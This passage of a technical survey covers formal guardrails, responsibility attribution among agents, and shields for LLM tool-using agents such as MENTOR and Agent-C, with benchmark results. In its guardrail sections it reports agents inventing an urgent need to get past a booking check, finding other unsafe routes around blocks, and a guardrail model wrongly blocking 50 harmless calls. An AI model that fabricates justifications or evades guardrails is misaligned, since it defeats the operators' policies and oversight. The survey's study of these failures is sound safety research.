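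But no shield could keep the original rules in the mine once high water and methane occurred together, because any action, including doing nothing, would break one of them. A fixed shield has to drop the pumping rule, drop the methane rule or let the agent decide, and the experiments included a shield of each kind. The objection therefore holds only for rules that the agent can still obey together.

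The designer can handle both cases by deciding in advance which rules are hard, meaning no repair may change them. Each method then needs a different precaution.

| Method | What remains guaranteed | How to protect a hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best-effort strategy | The agent never needlessly gives up its goal; success is certain only from a winning history. | First restrict the agent to moves that the hard rule allows. |
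| Max-guarantee | A fixed set of objectives | Require the rule to be in the set. |
| Max-observation | A minimum total value, from objectives that may vary | Guarantee the rule separately and maximize over the rest. |
| Adaptive shield | The current safety rules, while the current assumptions hold | Let the repair change only the other rules, and alert a person if that is not enough. |

At the crossing, G ¬(up ∧ train) should be hard and F up should be soft. Agent 1 can always keep the barrier down, so the hard rule needs no assumption about the train. In the mine, the ban on pumping near methane can also be hard, because the agent can always switch the pump off.

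The oxygen rule in *Seaquest* is harder to protect because it depends on how fast oxygen falls. The submarine can be at depth 92 and rises 4 units per step, so surfacing takes up to 23 steps and, at the faster rate, 46 units of oxygen. The rate changed when 48 units remained, which was just early enough. If it had changed at 40, the shield could not have saved a submarine at the bottom. Time matters in the real world too, because a mine keeps filling with water while the agent is paused for a repair. A hard rule therefore needs a safety margin that covers the time it takes to notice a wrong assumption and respond.

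## Which agent is responsible

After a collision at the level crossing, an investigator may want to know which agent broke its specification and which agent could have prevented the collision. These can be different agents, because the first question depends on what each agent was required to do and the second on what it was able to do. An agent may break a rule without harming anyone, or follow all its rules and still contribute to a collision.

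### Finding the move that broke a specification

The investigator looks for breaches by running each agent's own guardrail automaton over the record. An automaton raises an alarm as soon as no compliant strategy for its agent could have produced the history. Aminof and colleagues argue that the agent's move in the round of the first alarm caused the breach. Let v be that agent and h the history up to the end of that round.

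1. The alarm at h is the first, so the history one round shorter did not trigger it.
2. At least one compliant strategy σ of agent v is therefore consistent with the shorter history.
3. If v had followed σ for one more round, while the other agents kept to their own strategies, the new history would also have been consistent with σ. There would have been no alarm.
4. Agent v therefore had a move that would have kept it compliant, and made a different one.

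The third step holds whatever the other agents do, because only v's own moves determine whether a history is consistent with σ. An agent therefore cannot trigger another agent's alarm, even by violating its own specification. The argument does not cover an alarm on the empty history, which indicates an unrealizable specification rather than a problem with any agent's move.

Suppose that agent 1 sets the barrier in each round before agent 2 moves, and that agent 2 has the duty G ¬train. In round 0, agent 1 raises the barrier and agent 2 sends the train. Agent 2 has clearly broken its specification, but the verdict on agent 1 depends on how its duty reads:

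- Enforce₁(G ¬(up ∧ train)) is unconditional. Every compliant strategy keeps the barrier down, so agent 1's automaton raises its alarm too.
- Enforce₁(G ¬(up ∧ train), Enforce₂(G ¬train)) assumes that no train will come. Without trains there can be no collision, so every strategy of agent 1 complies, and only agent 2's automaton raises its alarm.

The table adds two more cases.

| Agent 1's duty to avoid collisions | Agent 2's duty | Round 0 | Who broke its specification |
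|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | No train | Barrier up, train comes | Both |
| Assumes no train | No train | Barrier up, train comes | Agent 2 |
| Unconditional | No train | Barrier up, no train | Agent 1 |
| Assumes no train | None | Barrier up, train comes | Neither |

In the third row, the lucky trace, agent 1 commits a breach although nothing happens. The automaton does not measure how large the risk was. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logic that can measure this by combining probability with time, knowledge and the strategic power of groups.

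The last row is the collision without a violation, in which agent 1 relied on a duty that agent 2 did not have.

A breach may not explain the outcome. Suppose agent 1 has the unconditional duty and raises the barrier in round 1, when no train comes, and again in round 3, when one does. Its automaton enters the alarm state in round 1 and stays there. But keeping the barrier down in round 1 would not have prevented the collision in round 3. To explain the collision, the investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

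### Making something happen and letting it happen

De Giacomo and colleagues, in their work on responsibility, make this comparison for one agent and an environment that includes everyone else. The outcome is an LTLf formula ω. An assumption E says which environment strategies are possible, namely those that enforce E. They define three kinds of causal responsibility:

- **Active:** the agent's strategy leads to ω against every possible environment strategy, although some other combination of agent and environment strategies would have avoided ω.
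- **Passive:** ω occurred, but a different agent strategy would have avoided it against the same environment strategy.
- **Inexcusable passive:** ω occurred, and a strategy that would have avoided it also dominates the agent's own. This means that it avoids ω against every environment strategy where the agent's own strategy does.

Active responsibility requires that ω was avoidable, so nobody is actively responsible for the sunrise. Passive responsibility is a weak notion because it relies on hindsight. An agent can offer the excuse that it had to choose before it knew what the environment would do. The excuse fails if a dominating strategy was available, since the agent could have chosen it without knowing more about the environment.

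Their example is a robot that looks after a plant for one day. It can water the plant in the morning, in the evening, both times or not at all, and it may rain at either time. Rain and watering count separately, even at the same time of day.

| Robot's strategy | Rain | Outcome | Robot's responsibility for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water morning and evening | Any | The plant got water at least once. | Active |
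| Water only in the morning | Evening only | The plant did not get water exactly once. | Passive, with an excuse |
| Never water | None | The plant got no water. | Passive, without an excuse |
| Never water | Evening only | The plant got water at least once. | None |

In the first row, the robot guarantees the outcome in any weather. In the second, the plant gets water twice. If the robot had never watered it, the evening rain would have watered it exactly once, so the robot is passively responsible. But never watering would have failed on a dry day, when watering in the morning succeeds. The robot has an excuse because no strategy that would have worked in the actual weather does at least as well as the robot's own strategy in every other case.

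De Giacomo and colleagues use the case in the third row to introduce passive responsibility. The case also meets the stricter definition, because watering the plant in the morning would have kept it from going dry in any weather. Not knowing the forecast therefore doesn't excuse the robot. In the last row, the rain alone caused the outcome, and anything else the robot could have done would only have added water.

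An agent can be both actively and passively responsible for the same outcome. A robot that waters the plant twice ensures that the plant does not get water exactly once, so it is actively responsible for that outcome. On a dry day it is also passively responsible without an excuse. Watering only in the morning would have succeeded that day and could not have done worse in any other weather, because watering twice always fails.

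By the same definitions, agent 1 is passively responsible without an excuse for all three collisions in the earlier table, because it could have prevented each one by keeping the barrier down, whatever agent 2 did. This holds even in the two cases where agent 1 broke no rule. The result assumes that agent 2 could follow any strategy. If E instead rules out trains, no environment strategy that E allows leads to a collision, and the definitions don't determine who is responsible if one occurs anyway. To explain an accident, an investigator should therefore base E on what could physically happen, which may include events that the agent's specification let it rule out.

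The choice of outcome matters just as much. In the two-round crossing, the barrier has to go up at least once without a collision. If agent 1 raises it in round 0 and a train comes, the agent has an excuse for missing this combined goal, because its strategy was best-effort for that goal, but it has no excuse for the collision itself, which a closed barrier would certainly have prevented. A verdict that an agent "had an excuse" must therefore name the formula it refers to.

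### Judging a strategy before it runs

The passive definitions above are for attributing responsibility after the agent and the environment have acted. Before they act, the agent anticipates passive responsibility for ω if at least one possible environment strategy would make it passively responsible for ω. The inexcusable version works the same way. For active responsibility, attribution and anticipation are the same, because the definition already covers every possible environment strategy.

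A robot has the goal of exactly one watering in a day and plans to water only in the morning. Before the day begins, it anticipates passive responsibility for missing this goal, because it may rain in the evening. No other strategy would avoid this, since every strategy misses the goal in some case where another would have reached it. But the robot does not anticipate inexcusable responsibility.

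Anticipation turns out to match three kinds of strategy that synthesis tools can already construct:

| Responsibility for ω | The agent anticipates it exactly when | Complexity in ω |
|---|---|---|
| Active | its strategy enforces ω, and ω is avoidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Passive | its strategy is not dominant for avoiding ω | PSPACE-complete |
| Inexcusable passive | its strategy is not best-effort for avoiding ω | 2EXPTIME-complete |

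The second row follows almost directly from the definitions. If the agent anticipates passive responsibility, its strategy σ fails to avoid ω against some environment strategy where another strategy σ′ succeeds, so by definition σ does not dominate σ′. If σ′ also dominates σ, then σ′ is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, so σ is not best-effort, which gives the third row.

A best-effort strategy always exists, so an agent can avoid anticipating inexcusable passive responsibility for missing its goal. The same strategy avoids ordinary passive responsibility whenever any strategy can. For these reasons, De Giacomo and colleagues consider inexcusable passive responsibility the most useful of the three notions for choosing a strategy.

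The algorithm tests for dominance by searching for two runs against the same environment strategy, one in which the agent follows σ and fails and another in which it departs from σ at some point and succeeds. An extra automaton checks that the environment makes the same moves in both runs for as long as the agent's moves are the same. The test uses memory polynomial in the length of ω, which puts the problem in PSPACE and makes it provably easier than the hardest problems in 2EXPTIME.

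Testing whether σ is best-effort is harder because the algorithm must first solve games, as best-effort synthesis does, to find the winning and pending positions. All runs of σ must succeed from every winning position it can reach, and at least one run must succeed from every pending position it can reach.

All three tests are 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the assumption E, because the algorithm has to work out which environment strategies enforce E. They take only polynomial time in the size of the agent's strategy. Constructing a strategy that avoids a given kind of responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. De Giacomo and colleagues do not report an implementation.

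### What a record leaves open

Attribution depends on what the environment would have done if the agent had acted differently, and a record doesn't show this. Suppose a gardener takes the place of the rain. The record shows that the robot watered the plant in the morning and the gardener watered it in the evening, so the plant did not get water exactly once. At least two gardeners fit this record:

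- One waters every evening and never in the morning. If the robot had done nothing, the plant would have got water exactly once, so the robot is passively responsible.
- The other waters in the evening, and also in the morning if the robot has not done so. The plant would have got water at least twice whatever the robot did, so the robot is not responsible.

De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent responsible on a history if at least one environment strategy that fits the history would make the agent responsible. Under this rule, the robot is passively responsible whichever gardener was at work. The rule is useful for finding everyone who might have made a difference, but it is a poor basis for punishment.

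*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar choice for a judge who does not know exactly what happened. A credulous judge holds a group responsible if it is responsible under at least one history that may have occurred. A cautious judge does so only if the group is responsible under all of them. The paper suggests that a cautious judge suits a murder case, while a doctor looking for the virus behind a death might prefer to be credulous and treat every suspect.

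De Giacomo and colleagues compute attribution on a history by adding a formula to E. The formula requires the environment to repeat its recorded responses as long as the agent makes its recorded moves, and does not constrain it once the agent deviates. The agent is passively responsible exactly when its strategy is not dominant for avoiding ω under this stronger assumption. The formula adds only polynomial time in the length of the history.

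The paper states the same result for inexcusable responsibility, with "best-effort" in place of "dominant", but for a completed run this test seems to remove excuses that the definition allows. Against every environment strategy that fits the record, the agent's strategy repeats the recorded run and so fails. Any strategy that would have succeeded against even one of them is therefore strictly better. The robot that watered in the morning before an evening of rain would lose its excuse, although its strategy was best-effort when the robot chose it. To judge an excuse fairly, an investigator has to compare strategies against all the environment strategies that were possible before the run.

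That comparison also requires the agent's whole strategy, including what it would have done in other weather. De Giacomo and colleagues write from the viewpoint of an agent that knows its own strategy. An outside auditor of a machine-learning agent usually has only the record of what happened. That is enough to run a guardrail automaton, but not to decide whether the agent had an excuse.

### Outcomes that no single agent could prevent

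Sometimes no agent is even passively responsible for an outcome that people plainly caused. In a well-known puzzle that Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss, one enemy poisons the water in a desert traveller's canteen, a second enemy then empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Without the first enemy he would still have died of thirst, and without the second he would have died of poison. Neither enemy is passively responsible, because neither could have saved him by acting differently alone, although they could have done so together.

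Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore attribute responsibility to groups. A group is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the history, it had a joint strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group within it had one. The members must also have been able to carry out the strategy with the information they had. In the desert, the two enemies form the only responsible group.

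Their main example has more than one such group. Four leaders visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison respectively, and W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of antidote. Each gram of antidote neutralizes a gram of poison, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and nobody knows what the others have done. All four drop their pills into the wine, which leaves a surplus of 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

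W and S could have saved the king if W had used his pill and S had not, because three grams of antidote with anywhere from 0 to 4 grams of poison never leave a fatal surplus. S and N could also have saved him, as could S and E, or N, E and W without S. There are therefore four responsible groups, and each leader belongs to at least one.

### Dividing responsibility

Once the groups are known, Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility among their members with the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for sharing a joint gain or cost. If the agents join a group one at a time, at some point one agent's arrival makes the group able to prevent the outcome. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is that agent.

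Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use the same method. In one of their examples, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 does not know whether guard 1 has loaded the gun, but guard 3 sees everything. Guard 3 cannot protect the prisoner alone, because the other two might kill him. Guard 3 can do so together with either of the others. There are six joining orders:

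| Joining order | Guard who makes prevention possible |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Guard 3 has a share of 4/6, and the others have 1/6 each. For the king's death, the same calculation gives S a share of 1/2 and each of the other leaders 1/6. In a round-0 collision at the crossing, either agent alone could have prevented the accident, so each has a share of 1/2.

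The guards' shares describe their power before anyone acts, which Baier and colleagues call forward responsibility. The researchers also define two kinds of backward responsibility, which apply to a particular run. The first, strategic responsibility, goes to groups that, at some point in the run, could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival with what they knew. Suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire and guard 3 does. By guard 3's turn, nobody else could still kill the prisoner, so guard 3 carries the whole responsibility.

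Causal responsibility, like passive responsibility, holds the other agents' strategies fixed. If guard 3 would have fired in any case, guard 3 again bears all the responsibility. If guard 3 fired only because guard 1 had loaded the gun, the prisoner would have survived had guard 1 left it unloaded, so guards 1 and 3 each bear 1/2. The run is the same in both cases, so the record alone is not enough to determine guard 1's share.

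The two kinds of backward responsibility, causal and strategic, can be divided very differently among agents when they lack knowledge. In another example, ten marksmen execute a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility. Each marksman has 1/10 of the strategic responsibility, because only all ten acting together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner.

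Not everyone agrees that agents who acted alike should share responsibility equally. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, only Suzy's throw is the cause, based on what would have happened if she had not thrown and Billy's stone had still missed. Baier and colleagues object that Billy's stone is not an agent and cannot choose to miss. They compare the case to two assassins who fire at the same moment. One bullet may arrive first, but both assassins would be morally and legally responsible. This reply is persuasive for blame, but an engineer looking for the component that physically caused a fault may still prefer Halpern and Pearl's answer.

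Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the division of responsibility to uncertain outcomes. Two vehicles approach a junction on a snowy road, and they crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They would still have crashed if both had failed to stop, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That leaves 0.88 to divide, and the Shapley value gives 0.64 to the first vehicle and 0.24 to the second. The first has the larger share because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

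Divisions of responsibility get harder to compute as agents are added, because each new agent doubles the number of possible groups. Baier and colleagues show that checking a single group takes polynomial time in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible run. Computing an agent's share is a much harder counting problem.

Dividing responsibility among agents also does not identify one agent to hold accountable. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) studies the gap that arises when a group decision procedure leaves no single agent accountable for the result. When every agent has perfect information, the only procedures without this gap are what the paper calls elected dictatorships. A designer who wants one accountable agent for every outcome may therefore have to concentrate power in a way the system was meant to avoid.

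### Asking a language model who caused a failure

All these methods need a formal model of what the agents can do. Teams of LLM agents often have none, and many researchers instead ask another language model to find the cause of a failure from a transcript of the run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which the model finds exactly that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it picks belongs to the right agent, even if the step is wrong.

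The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains transcripts from both hand-built and automatically generated teams of agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports these results for a configuration labelled "Direct LLM Screening":

| Type of team | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| Automatically generated | 42.1% | 29.4% |

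Some methods have achieved better figures than these. The paper's own method, EMFA, models how errors spread from step to step. On both types of team, it had the highest step accuracy of the methods the paper compared, but every method's step accuracy was well below its agent accuracy. EMFA and an earlier method that relies on the dependencies between agents also named the wrong agent more often on some of the longer transcripts, perhaps because the failures there did not fit the patterns these methods look for.

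Benchmark scores may not carry over to current agents either. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a typical dataset for this task, with 184 failed runs by teams that all used GPT-4o. Newer models may make different mistakes. Some tests also give the investigating model the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator may not have. *BLADE* (2026) withholds that answer from all the methods it compares.

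The labels in these datasets combine the two questions from the start of this section, because the decisive step has to be both an error and the cause of the failure. They also require exactly one such step per failure. In the crossing's first collision, two agents broke their specifications in the same round, and in the last collision, no agent did. Any model that had to name one decisive error would be wrong about both collisions.

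AgentRx, a method described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), is closer to a guardrail automaton. A language model first writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. The system checks every step of the transcript against them and passes a list of violations to a second model, which judges where the run went wrong. Working from this list is easier than judging the raw transcript, but the result depends on whether the first model wrote the right constraints. A guardrail automaton identifies the offending move without error, but only if someone has written a correct specification before the run.

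### What causal responsibility leaves out

De Giacomo and colleagues regard causal responsibility as necessary for moral and legal responsibility, but it is clearly not sufficient. Baier and colleagues leave intent, values and morality out of their account and therefore avoid the word "blameworthiness". If one agent raises the barrier to cause a crash and another raises it to let an ambulance through, their strategies may be identical, in which case both agents receive the same verdict.

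An agent's false beliefs can also affect how much it is to blame. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's theory measures causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and defines an agent's degree of blame as the responsibility it should expect to have, given what it believes. Under this theory, the enemy who poisoned the traveller's water has a causal responsibility of 0, because he did not cause the traveller's death from thirst, but his degree of blame is 1 if he was certain that the traveller would drink the water.

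Some philosophers deny that the ability to prevent an outcome is necessary for responsibility. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt imagined a person with a device in his brain that will force him to do something if he hesitates. He does it of his own accord, so the device never intervenes. Because he could not have avoided the outcome, he has neither active nor passive responsibility under the definitions above. Yet Frankfurt considered him morally responsible. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a variant in which a person shoots someone because of medication. They find no strategic responsibility there, which seems right, but under their test the person in Frankfurt's original case would have none either.

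The tests also do not account for whether an alternative was reasonable. Agent 1 could have prevented any collision by keeping the road closed forever, just as a railway could by running no trains. Courts deal with this by asking what duty a person had. In the common law of negligence, for example, a claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused. A guardrail automaton can help to establish a breach, if the specification is a fair statement of the duty, and a counterfactual test can help to establish causation. A negligence claim would fail for the lucky trace because there was no damage, and for the collision without a violation because neither agent breached a duty.

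Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that a legal system could use Shapley shares to divide a penalty among the members of a responsible group. Baier and colleagues caution that the shares only compare agents within one model of one situation. A different model of the same accident may produce different shares. Each model also includes only the agents its author put in. The manager who let agent 1 count on an empty track, and never told agent 2 to stay away, could have prevented the collision more easily than either agent. A counterfactual test would find this only if the model included the manager as another agent, whose first move is to assign the duties.

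## Synthesized guardrails for language-model agents

An LLM agent acts by calling software tools, so it can be modeled as a player in the games described so far. Its moves are tool calls, including a final call that ends the session. The environment's moves are the results of those calls, such as a distance, a rejected booking or a manager's refusal. Many organizations already have a rough specification in the procedures they wrote for human staff.

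Unlike a valve or a barrier, a language-model agent has calls and results that contain text and numbers, which yes-or-no atoms capture poorly. The agent can also read, so a guardrail can explain why it blocked a call and suggest a better one. Anand and colleagues designed MENTOR with both differences in mind. It turns a written manual into a strategy template, then uses the template to block some calls and recommend others.

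### From a manual to a template

Suppose a user asks for business-class travel from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The travel manual has three rules:

- Check the distance before any booking.
- Do not book a flight for a trip under 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

MENTOR processes the manual once and reuses the result for every task. One LLM translates the rules into formulas, and a second writes test sessions and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program checks the sessions against the formulas and reports every mismatch with the labels to the translator, which either corrects the formulas or disputes the label. A third LLM settles any remaining disputes. This process repeats until the formulas and labels agree or it reaches a fixed number of attempts. Agreement is some evidence that the formulas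 match the manual, but Anand and colleagues stress that it proves nothing about rules the test sessions don't cover.

The distance rule becomes ¬booked W distance_checked, and the flight rule becomes

G (distance_small → G ¬booked_flight).

The user's request adds the duty F booked_ok, where "booked_ok" is true only when the booking tool confirms success. The rule on business class concerns an argument of the call, so MENTOR writes it as a separate constraint:

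class = business → business_allowed.

Here "business_allowed" is true or false depending on the session so far. MENTOR checks such constraints with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for numbers and text that make a formula true. If a call violates a constraint, the solver can find arguments that satisfy it.

The temporal formulas become a game between the agent and its environment. Each position stores what the rest of the session still has to satisfy. The template then marks calls at each position as unsafe or as progressing, meaning that they help to fulfil an open duty. For the travel rules, the marks look like this:

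| Position | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | Book a train, book a flight, finish | Check the distance |
| Under 500 km | Book a flight, finish | Book a train |
| 500 km or more | Finish | Book a train, book a flight |
| Flight confirmed | None | Finish |

Each unsafe call in the table would break a rule immediately, so a monitor that reads only the history could block the same calls. In this example, the game adds only the last column.

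### During a session

When a task arrives, an LLM called the labeller converts text into the values that the formulas need. It turns the request into a structured record of the two cities, the class and whether the user gave an urgent reason, which here they did not. If the distance tool returns prose, the labeller reduces it to "under 500 km" or "500 km or more". A deterministic program then decides about each call.

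| Step | Proposed call | Decision | What MENTOR tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Block | Check the distance first. |
| 2 | Book a flight | Block | Check the distance first. |
| 3 | Check the distance (700 km) | Allow | A booking is still due. |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Block | Book economy instead. |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allow | Nothing further is due. |

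The simplest way to deliver these decisions is as text, a method Anand and colleagues call the prompt shield. If MENTOR blocks a call, the agent receives the relevant sentence of the manual and a specific call to make instead, with its arguments. If MENTOR allows a call while duties are open, it adds a reminder to the tool's result.

The token shield also changes how the model writes the call. An LLM produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The token shield sets a token's probability to 0 if it can lead only to unsafe tool names. A token that begins both "book_flight" and "book_train" stays available as long as either tool is safe. The shield adds η × b to the probability of a token that continues a progressing call, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the experiments, η is 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows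 with each step in which the agent does not make the call.

Suppose the distance is known to be 700 km, but the model would check it again with probability 0.9 and book a flight with probability 0.1. If each tool name were a single token, the boosted value for booking would be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which rescales to a probability of 40%. After one more distance check, the value would be 1.1 and the probability 55%; after another, they would be 1.6 and 64%. The formula comes from the STARs shields for learning agents but lacks their threshold, so booking becomes more likely with each repeated check but never certain.

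The token shield restricts each argument separately, so it can miss an unsafe combination. MENTOR therefore also checks the full call before the tool runs.

### Why blocking alone leaves agents stuck

A blocked call leaves the environment unchanged. The agent still has the same task and tools and almost the same text to read, so it often chooses the same call again. If the specification is realizable, a compliant move exists, but the agent receives no information about which move that is.

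Anand and colleagues observed this with three other guardrails. DynaGuard is an LLM trained to judge whether an agent's actions comply with a written policy. In one flight-booking session, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it wrongly treated every action as needing the user's confirmation. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it reached the limit. DynaGuard received only the calls that had gone through, so it could not detect the repetition.

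AgentSpec enforces rules written in a special-purpose language. On a business-class request similar to the one above, it blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting economy, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. Progent, in which an LLM writes and revises rules during the session, checked only that the class was one of the permitted words, so it let the business-class request through. The booking tool then rejected the request for lack of an urgent need, and agents often responded by inventing one.

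Dantas and colleagues describe a more drastic case from another study, in which guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated this result.

The set of compliant strategies contains the information these agents lacked. A move is safe if some compliant strategy makes it, and a safe move is progressing if it brings an open duty closer to fulfilment. The same distinction applies in a reachability game, where the strategy must move towards the target as well as stay in the winning region. A game solver computes both kinds of move, so unlike a list of forbidden calls, it can supply advice with almost no extra computation.

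A prompt shield works only if the agent follows its advice. In one simulated clinic, Llama 3.1 tried to give a patient milk without checking the inventory. The prompt shield specified which inventory call to make, but the model made other calls instead, tried the milk again and ended the session without treating the patient. With the token shield, which prevented it from writing the blocked call, the model checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

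### How much MENTOR helps

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. This measure is strict, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would complete all five only 59% of the time. The table shows some results for the prompt shield.

| Agent | Domain | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | AgentOrca, banking | 0% | 76% |
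| Llama 3.1 | AgentOrca, healthcare | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6 | AgentOrca, banking | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MANTRA, airline | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MANTRA, retail | 21% | 40% |
| Haiku 4.5 | MANTRA, airline | 55% | 64% |
| Haiku 4.5 | MANTRA, retail | 23% | 26% |

A small model that had failed completely on its own gained the most. Haiku 4.5's gain on retail was about two of 57 tasks, well within the margin of error.

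An agent's average success rate can rise because it completes more tasks or because it completes the same tasks more consistently. On the airline tasks, MENTOR made GPT-5.4 mini more consistent. With the shield, the agent succeeded in all five runs on 27 of 44 tasks, up from 15, but the number it completed at least once went from 32 to 31. On retail, the number of tasks Haiku 4.5 completed at least once rose from about 24 to 34, but it completed few of the new ones every time.

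The other guardrails did less well on MANTRA. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the share of single runs that succeeded was as follows:

| Domain | None | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% | 70% |
| Clinic | 48% | 54% | 45% | 47% | 78% | 68% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 33% | 31% | 53% | 57% |
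| Airline | 46% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 75% | 70% |

AgentSpec was the closest competitor to MENTOR and beat it on operations with the stronger Qwen3.6, 84% to 79%. Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules with MENTOR's translation loop. These rules scored about as well as those from AgentSpec's own generator, so the choice of generator probably does not explain the gap.

Without a shield, Qwen3 completed all five runs on 45% of the operations tasks in the main results but on 28% in a later test, a difference larger than several of the gains. The official scorer for SOP-Bench, which includes patient registration tasks, ignores the arguments of calls. Unshielded Qwen3 registered the patient with data that contradicted its own lookups in 68% of the runs that the scorer counted as successes. No successful run with the prompt shield had this fault.

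### Tests of the translator and the labeller

MENTOR's decisions are deterministic, but they depend on the output of two kinds of LLM. To test the translator, Anand and colleagues had several models formalize the same manual. They scored each set of formulas by the estimated probability that three runs of the same task all succeed. With Llama 3.1 as the agent on operations, the score was 47% with formulas by GPT-5.5 and 38% with formulas by Claude Opus 5, but 9% with Claude Sonnet and 11% with Qwen3.8. This pattern did not hold on retail, where Sonnet's formulas gave the best result for one agent.

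The labeller made an even bigger difference in the clinic. Qwen3 scored 80% on the same measure with GPT-4.1 as labeller, but between 2% and 7% with any of five open-weight models. With no shield, the same agent scored 33% in all five runs, so a shield with a poor labeller was much worse than none. On retail, all the labellers gave similar results.

A small model can learn to do the labelling. Anand and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on labels from GPT-4.1, and it reached 68% in the clinic although it had seen no examples from that group of domains. Using the small model also removes the GPT-4.1 labelling fee, which was at most 1.2 US cents per task.

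### Checking rules with a solver during generation

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces temporal rules without solving a game. Developers write the rules with operators such as "before" and "after", and can refer to tool-call arguments, earlier results and the contents of a database. For example, a rule can let an agent read an order only after it has identified the user, and only if the order belongs to that user.

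Each time the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the session and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. With an open-weight model, it can back up to the start of the tool's name and steer the model away from the rejected choice. Commercial models do not expose the probabilities needed for this, so Agent-C has to prompt them again. Both methods blocked every violation. With Qwen3-8B, backing up completed 42% of retail tasks, compared with 37% for prompting again, and used fewer tokens.

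The experiments used τ-bench, in which an LLM plays a customer of a shop or an airline. In one added test, the customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though the policy in its prompt forbade it, but refused when used with Agent-C.

Agent-C reports conformance, the share of sessions in which the agent followed the policy, and utility, the share in which it also completed the task.

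| Agent and domain | Conformance, alone | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, alone | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

Utility is more informative than the 100% score. An agent that called no tools would also score 100% on "before" rules, because it would never break one, and a sound checker reaches 100% by construction if the evaluation uses the rules it enforces. Utility rose in every row, although by five points or less for the commercial models.

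MENTOR's figures measure something closer to utility than to conformance, but no experiment has compared MENTOR with Agent-C. Anand and colleagues write that Agent-C's code was not available, although the Agent-C paper links to a public repository.

### Looking ahead

ContrAgent, the contract-based supervisor of Xiao and colleagues, keeps one formula for each contract's assumption and one for its guarantee. It rewrites both after each event, using formula progression, and blocks a call or a result when either formula simplifies to "false". This takes a fraction of a millisecond per call and requires neither a game nor a solver during the session. However, a formula may become impossible to satisfy before the rewriting reduces it to "false", so ContrAgent may block later than it could have.

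Because ContrAgent tracks each contract separately, it can also miss a conflict between two of them. For example, if one contract requires a confirmation right after each refund and another requires a log entry right after it, ContrAgent would allow the refund and then reject every possible next call. Its conflict check before deployment would not catch this, because a session without refunds satisfies both contracts. Agent-C tests all its rules together, so it catches conflicts among the rules it can express, but it has no operator for "right after".

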